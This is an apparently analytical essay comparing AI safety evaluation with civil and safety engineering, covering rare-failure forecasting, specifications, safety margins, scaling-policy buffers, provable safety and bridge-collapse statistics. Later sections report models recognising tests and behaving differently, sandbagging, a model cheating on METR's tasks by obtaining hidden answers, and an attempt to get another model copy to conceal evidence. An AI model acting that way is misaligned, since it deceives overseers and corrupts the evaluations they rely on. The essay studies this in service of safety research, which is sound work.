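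### Test prompts and real prompts

The 3/n bound applies only to the population of prompts that the testers sampled. If real users send different kinds of prompts, a situation called distribution shift, the bound no longer holds. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. The same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to measure the differences between sites well enough to use one site's failure rate to calculate the other's.

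OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in past conversations, after identifying details have been removed. Auditors count the bad replies and forecast how often users will encounter them after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested the method on four GPT-5 series models using about 1.3 million conversations, and finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the usage data.

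*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Engineers calculate how far a pile will settle before they load it, but few other AI safety tests make a numerical prediction that can be checked later. Getting the direction right is a modest success, though, and the method works least well when models use tools, because testers may have to rebuild the files and websites that the original model was changing.

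Old conversations can't include uses that people will invent only once the new model is available. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test. OpenAI acknowledges that it usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers, so the best evidence about real use often stays with the company whose model is being tested. Outsiders can start with public collections of chats, but these aren't a representative sample of a company's traffic.

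Even a perfect sample of 1.3 million conversations would be too small to measure the rate of a failure that occurs once in 100 million. Developers have to extrapolate to estimate rates that low.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Engineers extrapolate when they estimate the hundred-year flood, the level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. They may have only 40 or 50 years of measurements. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of curves, whatever the ordinary values look like. Engineers fit such a curve to the highest floods on record and extend it to estimate rarer ones.

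Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied this theory to language models. A simple pass or fail gives them nothing to extend, so they measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. They call this its elicitation probability, the chance p that one answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt may pass in an ordinary test and still have a p of 1 in 1,000. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest prompts, the score and its rarity then tend to fall on a straight line:

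ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of producing the bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 1,000. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −ln p by a quarter. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 should then produce the bad answer about 2% of the time, and the riskiest in a million about 5%. A developer can therefore predict bad answers from a test in which none appeared.

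For the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries aimed at extracting instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and checked them against the rest. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, which had not yet had safety training. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk, compared with 72% across all settings tested.

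The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, because it falsely reassures developers. The method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

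Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller trial with freely written answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it can act on its own.

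Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. A developer going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would have to extrapolate by six. The researchers expect the trend to hold that far, but nobody has checked. Flood engineers usually extrapolate much less, since estimating the hundred-year flood from a 50-year record only doubles the range. The researchers also assumed that test and real prompts come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Flood engineers don't face adapting attackers, but a changing climate or a new car park upstream can make old flood records a poor guide.

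Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on less convenient data and got worse results. They used real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about sixty, although they were extrapolating only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

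They trace such errors to two assumptions, that the line stays straight and that the test set contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Errors from the second assumption are harder to correct. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about a hundred. If the model responds differently to dangerous prompts than to others, no statistical method can predict its responses to them from its responses to the rest.

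Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its scores on common prompts predict its scores on rare ones. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. On the toxic prompts, the improvement for one small model was typically about threefold. Structural engineers similarly prefer ductile structures, which bend before they break. But a developer can train against a rare kind of prompt only if the training data contain some examples of it, so the method does not cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

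Eshra and colleagues borrow more directly from engineering. They use subset simulation, a method Au and Beck published in 2001 for calculating small failure probabilities. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Suppose 1 prompt in 10 makes a model write an unusually long answer, 1 in 10 of those prompts makes it write a much longer one, and 1 in 10 of those makes it run on almost without end. The last event then has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a small sample. With as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, the researchers measured runaway answers in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

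The calculation works, but its prompts are artificial strings generated by a mathematical procedure, and a different procedure gives different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. An engineer running the same calculation for a tower can use decades of wind measurements. The closest equivalent for a language model is its users' conversations, and only the developers hold those for the leading models.

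### What safety benchmarks measure

Most published safety tests don't attempt any of this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks against the practice of safety engineering, which describes a risk by how likely a harmful event is and how severe its consequences would be. Of these benchmarks, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass and failure rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The reviewers concluded that, across the sample, neither likelihood nor severity was measured in a calibrated way that could support a decision about risk.

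The benchmarks' coverage was also narrow. The review classed 170 of them as tests of known risks with triggers fixed in advance. It classed only five as tests of well-documented machine learning weaknesses that safety tests tend to ignore, such as distribution shift.

Many researchers build benchmarks to compare models, and a pass rate on a shared set of prompts is good enough for that, but it isn't the probability of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest calling it an observed frequency, and multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a public collection of chats, requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common as those about self-harm. The estimated rates of unrefused requests are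 therefore about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a much wider gap than the refusal rates suggest. This calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, and neither estimate measures how much harm an unrefused request does.

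## Specifications and safety margins

Engineers who test a foundation pile work from a written specification of the load it must carry, the ground it will stand in and the settlement the owner will accept. People who test AI models often have no such specification, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could write one. Safety margins require a specification because they are measured from a stated requirement.

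### What a bridge must do

Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), argues that nobody can write a specification for the most advanced AI. Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match the most capable humans in every area and can act on their own. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says he watched that kind of engineering closely but doesn't claim to be an expert in it.

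His colleagues knew what each part had to do. A sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, within fixed limits of noise and drift, in a stated environment. A bridge designer knows that the bridge must not fall, or sway more than a set amount under given wind and traffic. These engineers also have a theory for predicting the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts. They run tests mainly to check that theory, much as foundation engineers compare a pile's measured settlement with the settlement they calculated.

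Byrnes then imagines an owner who wants an AGI to found and run a hugely profitable company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him instructions for running a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI founder would likewise do things that nobody can describe today, and do them too fast for people to follow. The owner wants the AGI because it can find opportunities that nobody else has thought of, so nobody could write a complete list of correct actions for it.

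This is convincing for a model that founds companies on its own, but much less so for one that answers questions about electricity bills, because the supplier can say in some detail what a correct answer contains.

### Achiam's case for writing it down

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, whom he describes as OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment. In tweets from 2021 and 2022, Achiam called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise clever people had ever made. He wanted AGI researchers to write a specification, however painful the work, and pictured hundreds of pages of specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

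Achiam doesn't have to claim that anyone can foresee an AGI's business plan. A specification could limit what an AGI may do, just as a building code limits what an architect may do without explaining how to design a good office. One reader of Byrnes's post gave the example of a device that lightning must never strike. Its engineers don't need to predict everywhere it will go if they make sure it is never outside in a thunderstorm. Anton Troynikov similarly suggested that engineers can measure and limit the computing power and electricity an AGI uses, even if they don't know what it will decide.

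Current practice also favours Achiam. Another reader pointed out that a large part of safety work on systems like ChatGPT already consists of writing a giant specification. The specification covers how the model should respond to requests for a bioweapon or medical advice and to questions about whether it is conscious, and it grows as models become more capable. This reader broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but thought people who distrust abstract arguments about the future would reasonably rely on the present trend.

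A third reader wanted engineers to aim for something like 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks. Car makers' engineering is worth having even though it doesn't solve every problem that traffic causes for society. Such high reliability may be expensive, though. Someone with long experience of large cloud systems said in the same discussion that beyond about 99.9%, each further improvement requires far more money than the one before, and far greater sacrifices in features and development speed.

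In response to the point about limits, Byrnes thinks a 300-page document doesn't help with the hard part, which is getting an AGI to comply. If developers make the AGI obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, he says, a clever system will find loopholes, however long the list. If they can make it obey the spirit, the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things."

Byrnes is right that a longer specification doesn't produce compliance, but he underestimates its value. Honest, well-meaning engineers still need long codes because they forget things and disagree about what counts as adequate. Testers can also use a specification to decide what to look for, and outsiders can use it to see when a developer has broken its own rules. Achiam's hundreds of pages would be useful in these ways even if the compliance problem Byrnes raises remained unsolved.

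Byrnes distinguishes reliability on narrow tasks from robustness. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h could still fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that developers can make language models reliable in this limited sense, but despite years of work, nobody has made one that users cannot jailbreak, or talk out of its restrictions. The difficulty is distribution shift, a change in the conditions a system faces. He believes that engineers can predict a system's behaviour under a large shift only if they understand the system deeply.

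### Why Byrnes still wants the engineering

Byrnes argues that these methods don't fit AGI, but concludes that AGI needs them anyway. His former colleagues could expose their sensor package to heat and radiation in a laboratory, but they could not test it in the sun's atmosphere, so it had to work the first time, and it did. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects that AGI will also have to work the first time, because developers cannot rehearse the moment when such systems first have a real opportunity to take power permanently.

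Even if AI improves gradually and developers can learn from each model before building the next, the earlier tests don't make the decisive one any safer. Byrnes compares this gradual approach to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then one two tenths of the size, and so on.

He therefore calls the engineering practices the bare minimum for making the task "very difficult" instead of hopeless. He suspects that the specification would have to describe an AGI's motives or disposition, since nobody can list its actions, and he says he doesn't know how to write such a specification. He also thinks that AI companies lack the ability, culture, time and, for the most part, the desire to do this work.

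Byrnes and Achiam agree on more than their exchange suggests, since both want AI developers to work like engineers of missiles and spacecraft. Achiam thinks they can begin now by writing things down, while Byrnes thinks a specification is of little use for AGI until somebody has a theory of how to make a system meet it.

### A definition of unsafe

In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023) that this only makes sense if the system has requirements and could fail them. For example, a manufacturer may rate a metal rod for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures. A test can then show that the rod passes, or that it passes at one temperature and fails at another. Testers of language models look for known kinds of failure, but they have no agreed standard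 for what a model must and must not do. Manheim concludes that checking a model's safety is meaningless until somebody provides one, and that a model released without a clear statement of its safe uses is unsafe.

Readers objected that a rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. One added that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though bears have no specification. Another argued that if skilled testers try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, this is some evidence the model is hard to misuse, even if the testers never defined "dangerous" precisely.

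These objections succeed against the strong version, but Manheim replied with a narrower one: someone who cannot say in what specific way a system might be unsafe should not claim that it is safe in that way. This standard is modest and hard to dispute. "Our safest model yet" fails it because a listener cannot tell what would make the claim false. Russell's red lines meet it because "this system will not copy itself without permission" describes an event that somebody could observe.

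### A safety factor of 3

Once engineers know what a structure must do, they decide how much strength to add. Koen Holtman, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), uses the example of a bridge to explain how they decide and why the decision will be harder for AI developers.

In his example, engineers turn the drawing of a bridge into a computer model made of many small connected pieces that deform under load. They run the model many times, varying the weather, the traffic and other conditions within plausible limits. In every run, the force on each piece of steel must stay below the strength of that steel divided by a safety factor, say 3. Holtman describes the 3 as the sum of several uncertainties:

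- Real steel varies in strength, but the manufacturer's quality control provides good figures for how much.
- Future storms, earthquakes and traffic are harder to estimate. Engineers have past records, but these say little about the rarest extremes.
- The bridge and its surroundings affect each other. Wind can make the deck oscillate, the traffic adds to the motion, and drivers may react to it in ways nobody foresaw.

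The last of these is the hardest to deal with, because such feedback can change from orderly to chaotic behaviour, and neither equations nor large numbers of simulations reliably predict when it will. Holtman expects this problem to be worse in an AI system, especially one that keeps learning from the people it interacts with.

Bridge designers still have to pick a number. According to Holtman, they rely on what he calls a safety culture, a set of written and unwritten rules that a profession has agreed on for decisions that science alone cannot settle. The rules may prescribe certain simulations, or let experts rely on gut feeling at certain points. They also reflect values. Car designers, for example, accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do. The rules change over time, sometimes because the old ones led to a disaster.

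Holtman meets the same problem in his own design for an AI-run factory. He leaves five metres of mostly empty space around the computer, with sensors to detect anything that enters. Five metres is easy to measure, but he has no calculation to show that it is enough, and he says that choosing such figures is the same kind of problem as choosing the 3. AI developers could adopt his idea of a safety culture now, but they lack the long record of standing and fallen bridges that makes the engineers' culture worth trusting.

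Engineers can also overstate a safety margin by measuring it from the wrong point. George Vose, in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), complained that his colleagues calculated the factor of safety from the load that would break the iron. Good iron stretches permanently at about half that load and is then no longer fit for a bridge, so a nominal factor of six was really about three. An AI developer can make the same mistake by measuring from the point where a model could cause a catastrophe unaided, even though the model may give serious help to a human attacker well before that.

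### Buffers below a capability threshold

The closest thing AI developers have had to a safety factor is a buffer between a test result and a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Developers set the test so that a model triggers a warning while it is still some way below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) expressed this distance in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, with a sixfold buffer. A model that fell just short of setting off the alarm in one test could have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase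 in effective compute. The company said it would design its tests to leave an adequate buffer but did not give a size. Both companies also planned to test every three months for progress made through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

It is misleading to judge the buffer's factor of six by the standards of bridges, where it would be generous. A pile's safety margin is informative because engineers can rank loads by size. The buffer works the same way only if danger rises predictably with effective compute.

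Suppose the alarm sounds when a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and the developer's threshold is 50%. The odds of success must rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, to reach the threshold. If the odds grow in proportion to effective compute, this takes four times as much compute. If they grow with the square of compute, it takes only twice as much, and the model could pass both the alarm and the threshold between two tests. If they grow with the square root, it takes sixteen times as much. To know how large a buffer the alarm gives, the developer therefore needs to know beforehand how the odds grow with compute. Users can also add software tools that make a model more capable without further training, and a buffer measured in compute doesn't account for these gains.

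*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggested a different scale, in which companies define their levels by the yearly probability of severe harm before safeguards. The threshold for the third level would be 100 times lower than that for the fourth, so if the fourth were set at 1 in 10,000 a year, the third would be 1 in a million. Probability is the right scale for a margin because it measures what people care about. But a company can use it only if it can estimate such probabilities to within much less than a factor of 100, and the forecasting methods for language models are often off by more than that.

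In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that its higher safety levels described systems nobody had yet built. Biologists can name the pathogens that belong at their highest safety level, whereas Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the company's policy page, lists version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports with external review. The notes on the safety levels are now in an appendix. A written report lets the company explain how far a model is from danger and why, which a single multiple of compute could not do, but it gives outsiders a less fixed standard to hold the company to.

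### Designing for safety instead of testing for it

Some researchers think that developers will never get adequate margins from tests and should build systems whose safety they can prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this programme. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio.

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that shows, in a form others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit, which improves with more computation.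 For a warehouse robot, the world model would describe how the robot and the workers move, the specification might limit collisions to one per million hours, and the verifier would check whether the robot's control program meets that limit under the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. Someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and testers would have practically no chance of finding it. Good test results can also stop being reliable when conditions change after deployment, which is called distribution shift. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

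They also describe steps short of full proof. If two independent detectors each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. One of Byrnes's readers similarly hoped that a data centre full of mostly well-behaved AGI copies could keep the few bad ones in check. But the calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Two models that learned from similar data may well miss the same requests, and copies of one model are even more likely to.

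The proposal meets Byrnes's demand for a theory but leaves open his question of who can write one. A proof about a warehouse robot only has to cover a building with known walls. For a chatbot, the world model would have to include the people who read its answers and what they do next, and the specification would need a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once, or learned ones. The guarantee can be no better than the world model. Even a valid proof that a bridge could carry its traffic would have been useless at Schoharie Creek if the model had assumed that the soil would stay in place.

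### The bridges of the 1870s

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show that other fields made the same transition. They write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. However, they misinterpret the 25% figure.

A footnote in David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge puts the number of bridges that fell in the 1870s at about forty a year, "or about one out of every four built". The blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020) reproduces the footnote. McCullough was comparing the number of bridges that fell with the number built in the same period, and these were not the same bridges. The railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, which collapsed under a train in December 1876, counts as a fall of the 1870s although it was already eleven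 years old. A road bridge at Groveland, Massachusetts, finished in 1872, lost a span in January 1881, so it isn't among the falls of the 1870s even though it collapsed within ten years.

The quarter is doubtful even as a ratio. If the forty bridges that fell each year were one in four of those built, Americans built only about 160 a year, yet Vose mentioned a single disreputable company that had put up hundreds. The figure of forty is better supported, because Vose, who was writing at the time, also gave it. He counted more than 200 railway bridges that had broken down in ten years, and reported that bridge-builders estimated at least 200 road bridges had too, which he considered far too low.

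The modern rate has a different denominator, the number of bridges standing. Records from one US state transport department over 25 years give about 1 failure per 4,700 bridges a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 2,700. That is about 0.2% per decade, and the upper end of the interval, 0.37%, fits the "less than 0.4%" of Dalrymple and colleagues. A comparison with the 1870s requires the number of bridges then standing in the United States, which neither McCullough's footnote nor Vose gives. 400 falls in a decade would be a rate of 2% if there were 20,000 bridges, but only 0.4%, hardly worse than today, if there were 100,000. Bridges have very probably become safer, but these figures don't show by how much.

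They also don't show that engineers had lacked the theory to design safe bridges. According to Invention & Technology's *The Golden Age Of The Iron Bridge*, Squire Whipple introduced an iron truss bridge based on scientific principles in 1841. Structure magazine's *Ashtabula Bridge Failure* notes that a railway bridge Whipple built in 1853 was still carrying traffic. It also reports that the inquest blamed errors in the design, construction and erection of the Ashtabula bridge. Vose thought that the safety of most bridges was a matter of "fact and of arithmetic". He blamed dishonest builders, officials who bought whatever was cheapest, and the lack of competent inspection to hold builders to those calculations.

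Vose does support Dalrymple and colleagues on their main point, that a passed test is a poor substitute for understanding. One company tested a new road bridge with less than a quarter of the load it had promised the bridge would carry safely, and the county commissioners were delighted when it stood. A nearly identical bridge, which the same company had tested in the same way, collapsed in less than ten years under a single team of horses and a little snow, which together weighed no more than half the test load. Vose wrote that five minutes of honest arithmetic would have condemned that bridge on the day it was finished. The bridge-builders of the 1870s neglected a calculation they could have done, but AI developers have no equivalent for a language model and would have to invent one.

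### Designers who want the bridge to fall

Critics of the proof-based approach object that bridge design rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed by exploiting something the rules don't cover. Building codes work among mostly honest engineers, but this is weak evidence that similar rules would restrain a capable AI with other aims, or one that searches so hard for a high score that it finds gaps in the rules by accident.

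Defenders reply that a mathematical proof can cover every action open to an adversary of a specified kind, while red teaming covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Anyone can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the designer or an expert the designer has paid. This is an advantage over an engineer's signature on a drawing, and it would have exposed the company that built the Groveland bridge and promised the county about four times the load the bridge could safely carry.

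But the proof covers only the kinds of adversaries and the harms named in its specification. A hostile designer who follows the specification and looks for what it omits is like the AGI in Byrnes's dilemma, which obeys the letter of a long list. Checking the proof more carefully won't reveal the omission, because the proof is correct and the omission is in the specification.

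## When the system under test reacts to the test

A foundation pile sinks by the same amount under a given load whether or not an engineer measures it. But a language model can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may behave differently when tested.

Manufacturers have designed a few engineered products to react to tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and some manufacturers have manipulated fire tests on building products. A commenter on Marcus's article about Hassabis predicts that AI developers would likewise train their models to spot a test if regulators fixed its form in advance. Regulators could keep their tests secret and change them often, but the commenter expects some people would then call them unaccountable.

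Language models appear to learn to detect tests during ordinary training, whereas the Volkswagen cars needed software written for that purpose.

### How researchers measure awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can count how often this reasoning mentions that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, citing Anthropic's published safety documentation. The companies used different tests, so their percentages can't be compared.

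These counts are lower limits, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore ask the model directly. They show it a recorded conversation, from either a test or real use, and ask it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was probably part of a benchmark. The conversation's score is the share of the model's answers that point to a test.

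They ran this on 746 conversations, 413 of them from tests. They measure each model's performance by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

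Whether a model appears to recognize a test depends a good deal on the question it is asked. On two sets of realistic software and office tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the conversations came from a test suite, but almost never that their purpose was to measure performance. The result also depends on which model wrote the real conversations used for comparison. In one experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores, so some apparent test awareness is sensitivity to another model's style.

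Li and colleagues treat a model's score on the direct question as an upper limit on its awareness, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they acknowledge nobody has tested. A model that concealed its awareness would get a misleadingly low score.

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose parameters are public. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one saying it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity. They used this difference to sort other prompts into tests and real conversations. In every model, the difference in at least one layer sorted the prompts with a score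 above 0.7, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The signal was already present before fine-tuning in the two models for which they had an earlier version.

The models rarely put any of this into words. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness. The prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no better than a random signal would give. The internal signal may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions, which differ from real chats in many ways. Even so, the lack of any mention of a test in a model's reasoning doesn't show that the model took the test for real use.

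### What awareness does to a passed test

Recognising a test affects the result only if the model then behaves differently. The evidence that this happens comes mainly from experiments in which researchers strengthen or suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite several, including Anthropic's work on its own models, in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. When Heidari and colleagues intervened on the signal in four models, the models' output referred more to being tested, though strong interventions sometimes broke the output altogether. These experiments show that the signal can affect behaviour, but not how often it does so without intervention, which Li and colleagues list as an open problem.

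A model may behave better in a test because it is being watched, or worse because it treats the setting as a simulation without consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use information about the test to cheat.

Good behaviour under observation undermines the arithmetic of clean test runs. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. On the rest it fails at the rate p, which is also its failure rate in real use. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on p is no longer 3/n but:

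p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r) × n)

With 10,000 clean trials, the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000 if the model recognises 90% of the prompts, and to 3 in 100 if it recognises 99%. If the model recognises every prompt, the test provides no evidence about real use, however long it runs. Testers could correct for awareness if they knew r, but the methods above give only rough limits on it.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested, according to Heidari and colleagues, who cite a 2026 Anthropic document.

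The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like actual use. OpenAI does this by having a new model continue real conversations, which give it fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would. Some clues may remain. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with new ones, the style of the model that wrote the originals still affected the scores.

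### A measurement that depends on conduct

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The test tasks are mostly programming problems. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks, it obtained hidden information about the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

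The time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest and is an extreme extrapolation, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the longest of METR's tasks at about a day. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

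Foundation engineers also need a convention for deciding when a pile has failed, and a different convention would change the pile's measured strength somewhat. The change would not be as large as a factor of 24, because a pile can reach the required load only by bearing it.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI, and only slightly on the test designed for the purpose.

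METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. The model's misconduct was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would probably have come to light too. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. An engineer who measures less settlement than in the last test does not have to consider concealment. METR says that telling real improvement from better concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

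### Shlegeris's objection to safety engineering

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks problems of this kind make safety engineering the wrong field to copy. He criticises the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors use safety cases, and many people want AI developers to use them too.

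Shlegeris describes safety engineering as mostly a matter of managing complexity. An aircraft has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand and can test each one, and their main task is to make sure that the whole fails rarely enough under realistic conditions. An advanced AI system might be simple by comparison, with one model and some software tools around it. The trouble would come from inside the model, which nobody understands, and from people or models that actively try to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris says that attempts to adapt safety cases to such opponents are still experimental. He doesn't think information security is a good template either, because although it deals with adversaries, it too is mostly about managing complexity.

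Some of Shlegeris's readers disputed that AI is simple in the sense he meant, because a model's failures can depend on how stable its goals are or how easily people can detect bad intentions, which are harder to analyse than aircraft parts. Another objection was that a model doesn't have to be an adversary. If alignment research succeeded, developers could show that a model has no hostile aims, and an ordinary safety case might then be enough. Shlegeris accepted that this was possible in theory and that he had assumed otherwise.

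His argument is strongest against the claim that engineering methods transfer to AI. A failure probability for a pile makes sense because soil doesn't look for the engineer's mistakes. If a model does, its failures will cluster wherever the testers didn't check, and a failure rate measured elsewhere will be of little use. But neither this nor the opacity of models weakens the claim about the burden of proof.

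### How nuclear sites plan for attackers

One supporter of Shlegeris's view added that, as far as he knew, industries facing high-stakes adversaries do not have to show that risks are below an acceptable level. Nuclear power is at least a partial counterexample. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant owners to protect against a design basis threat, which is a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The attackers described are well trained, armed and willing to die, and may have help from an insider. The description also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Details such as the number of attackers are secret.

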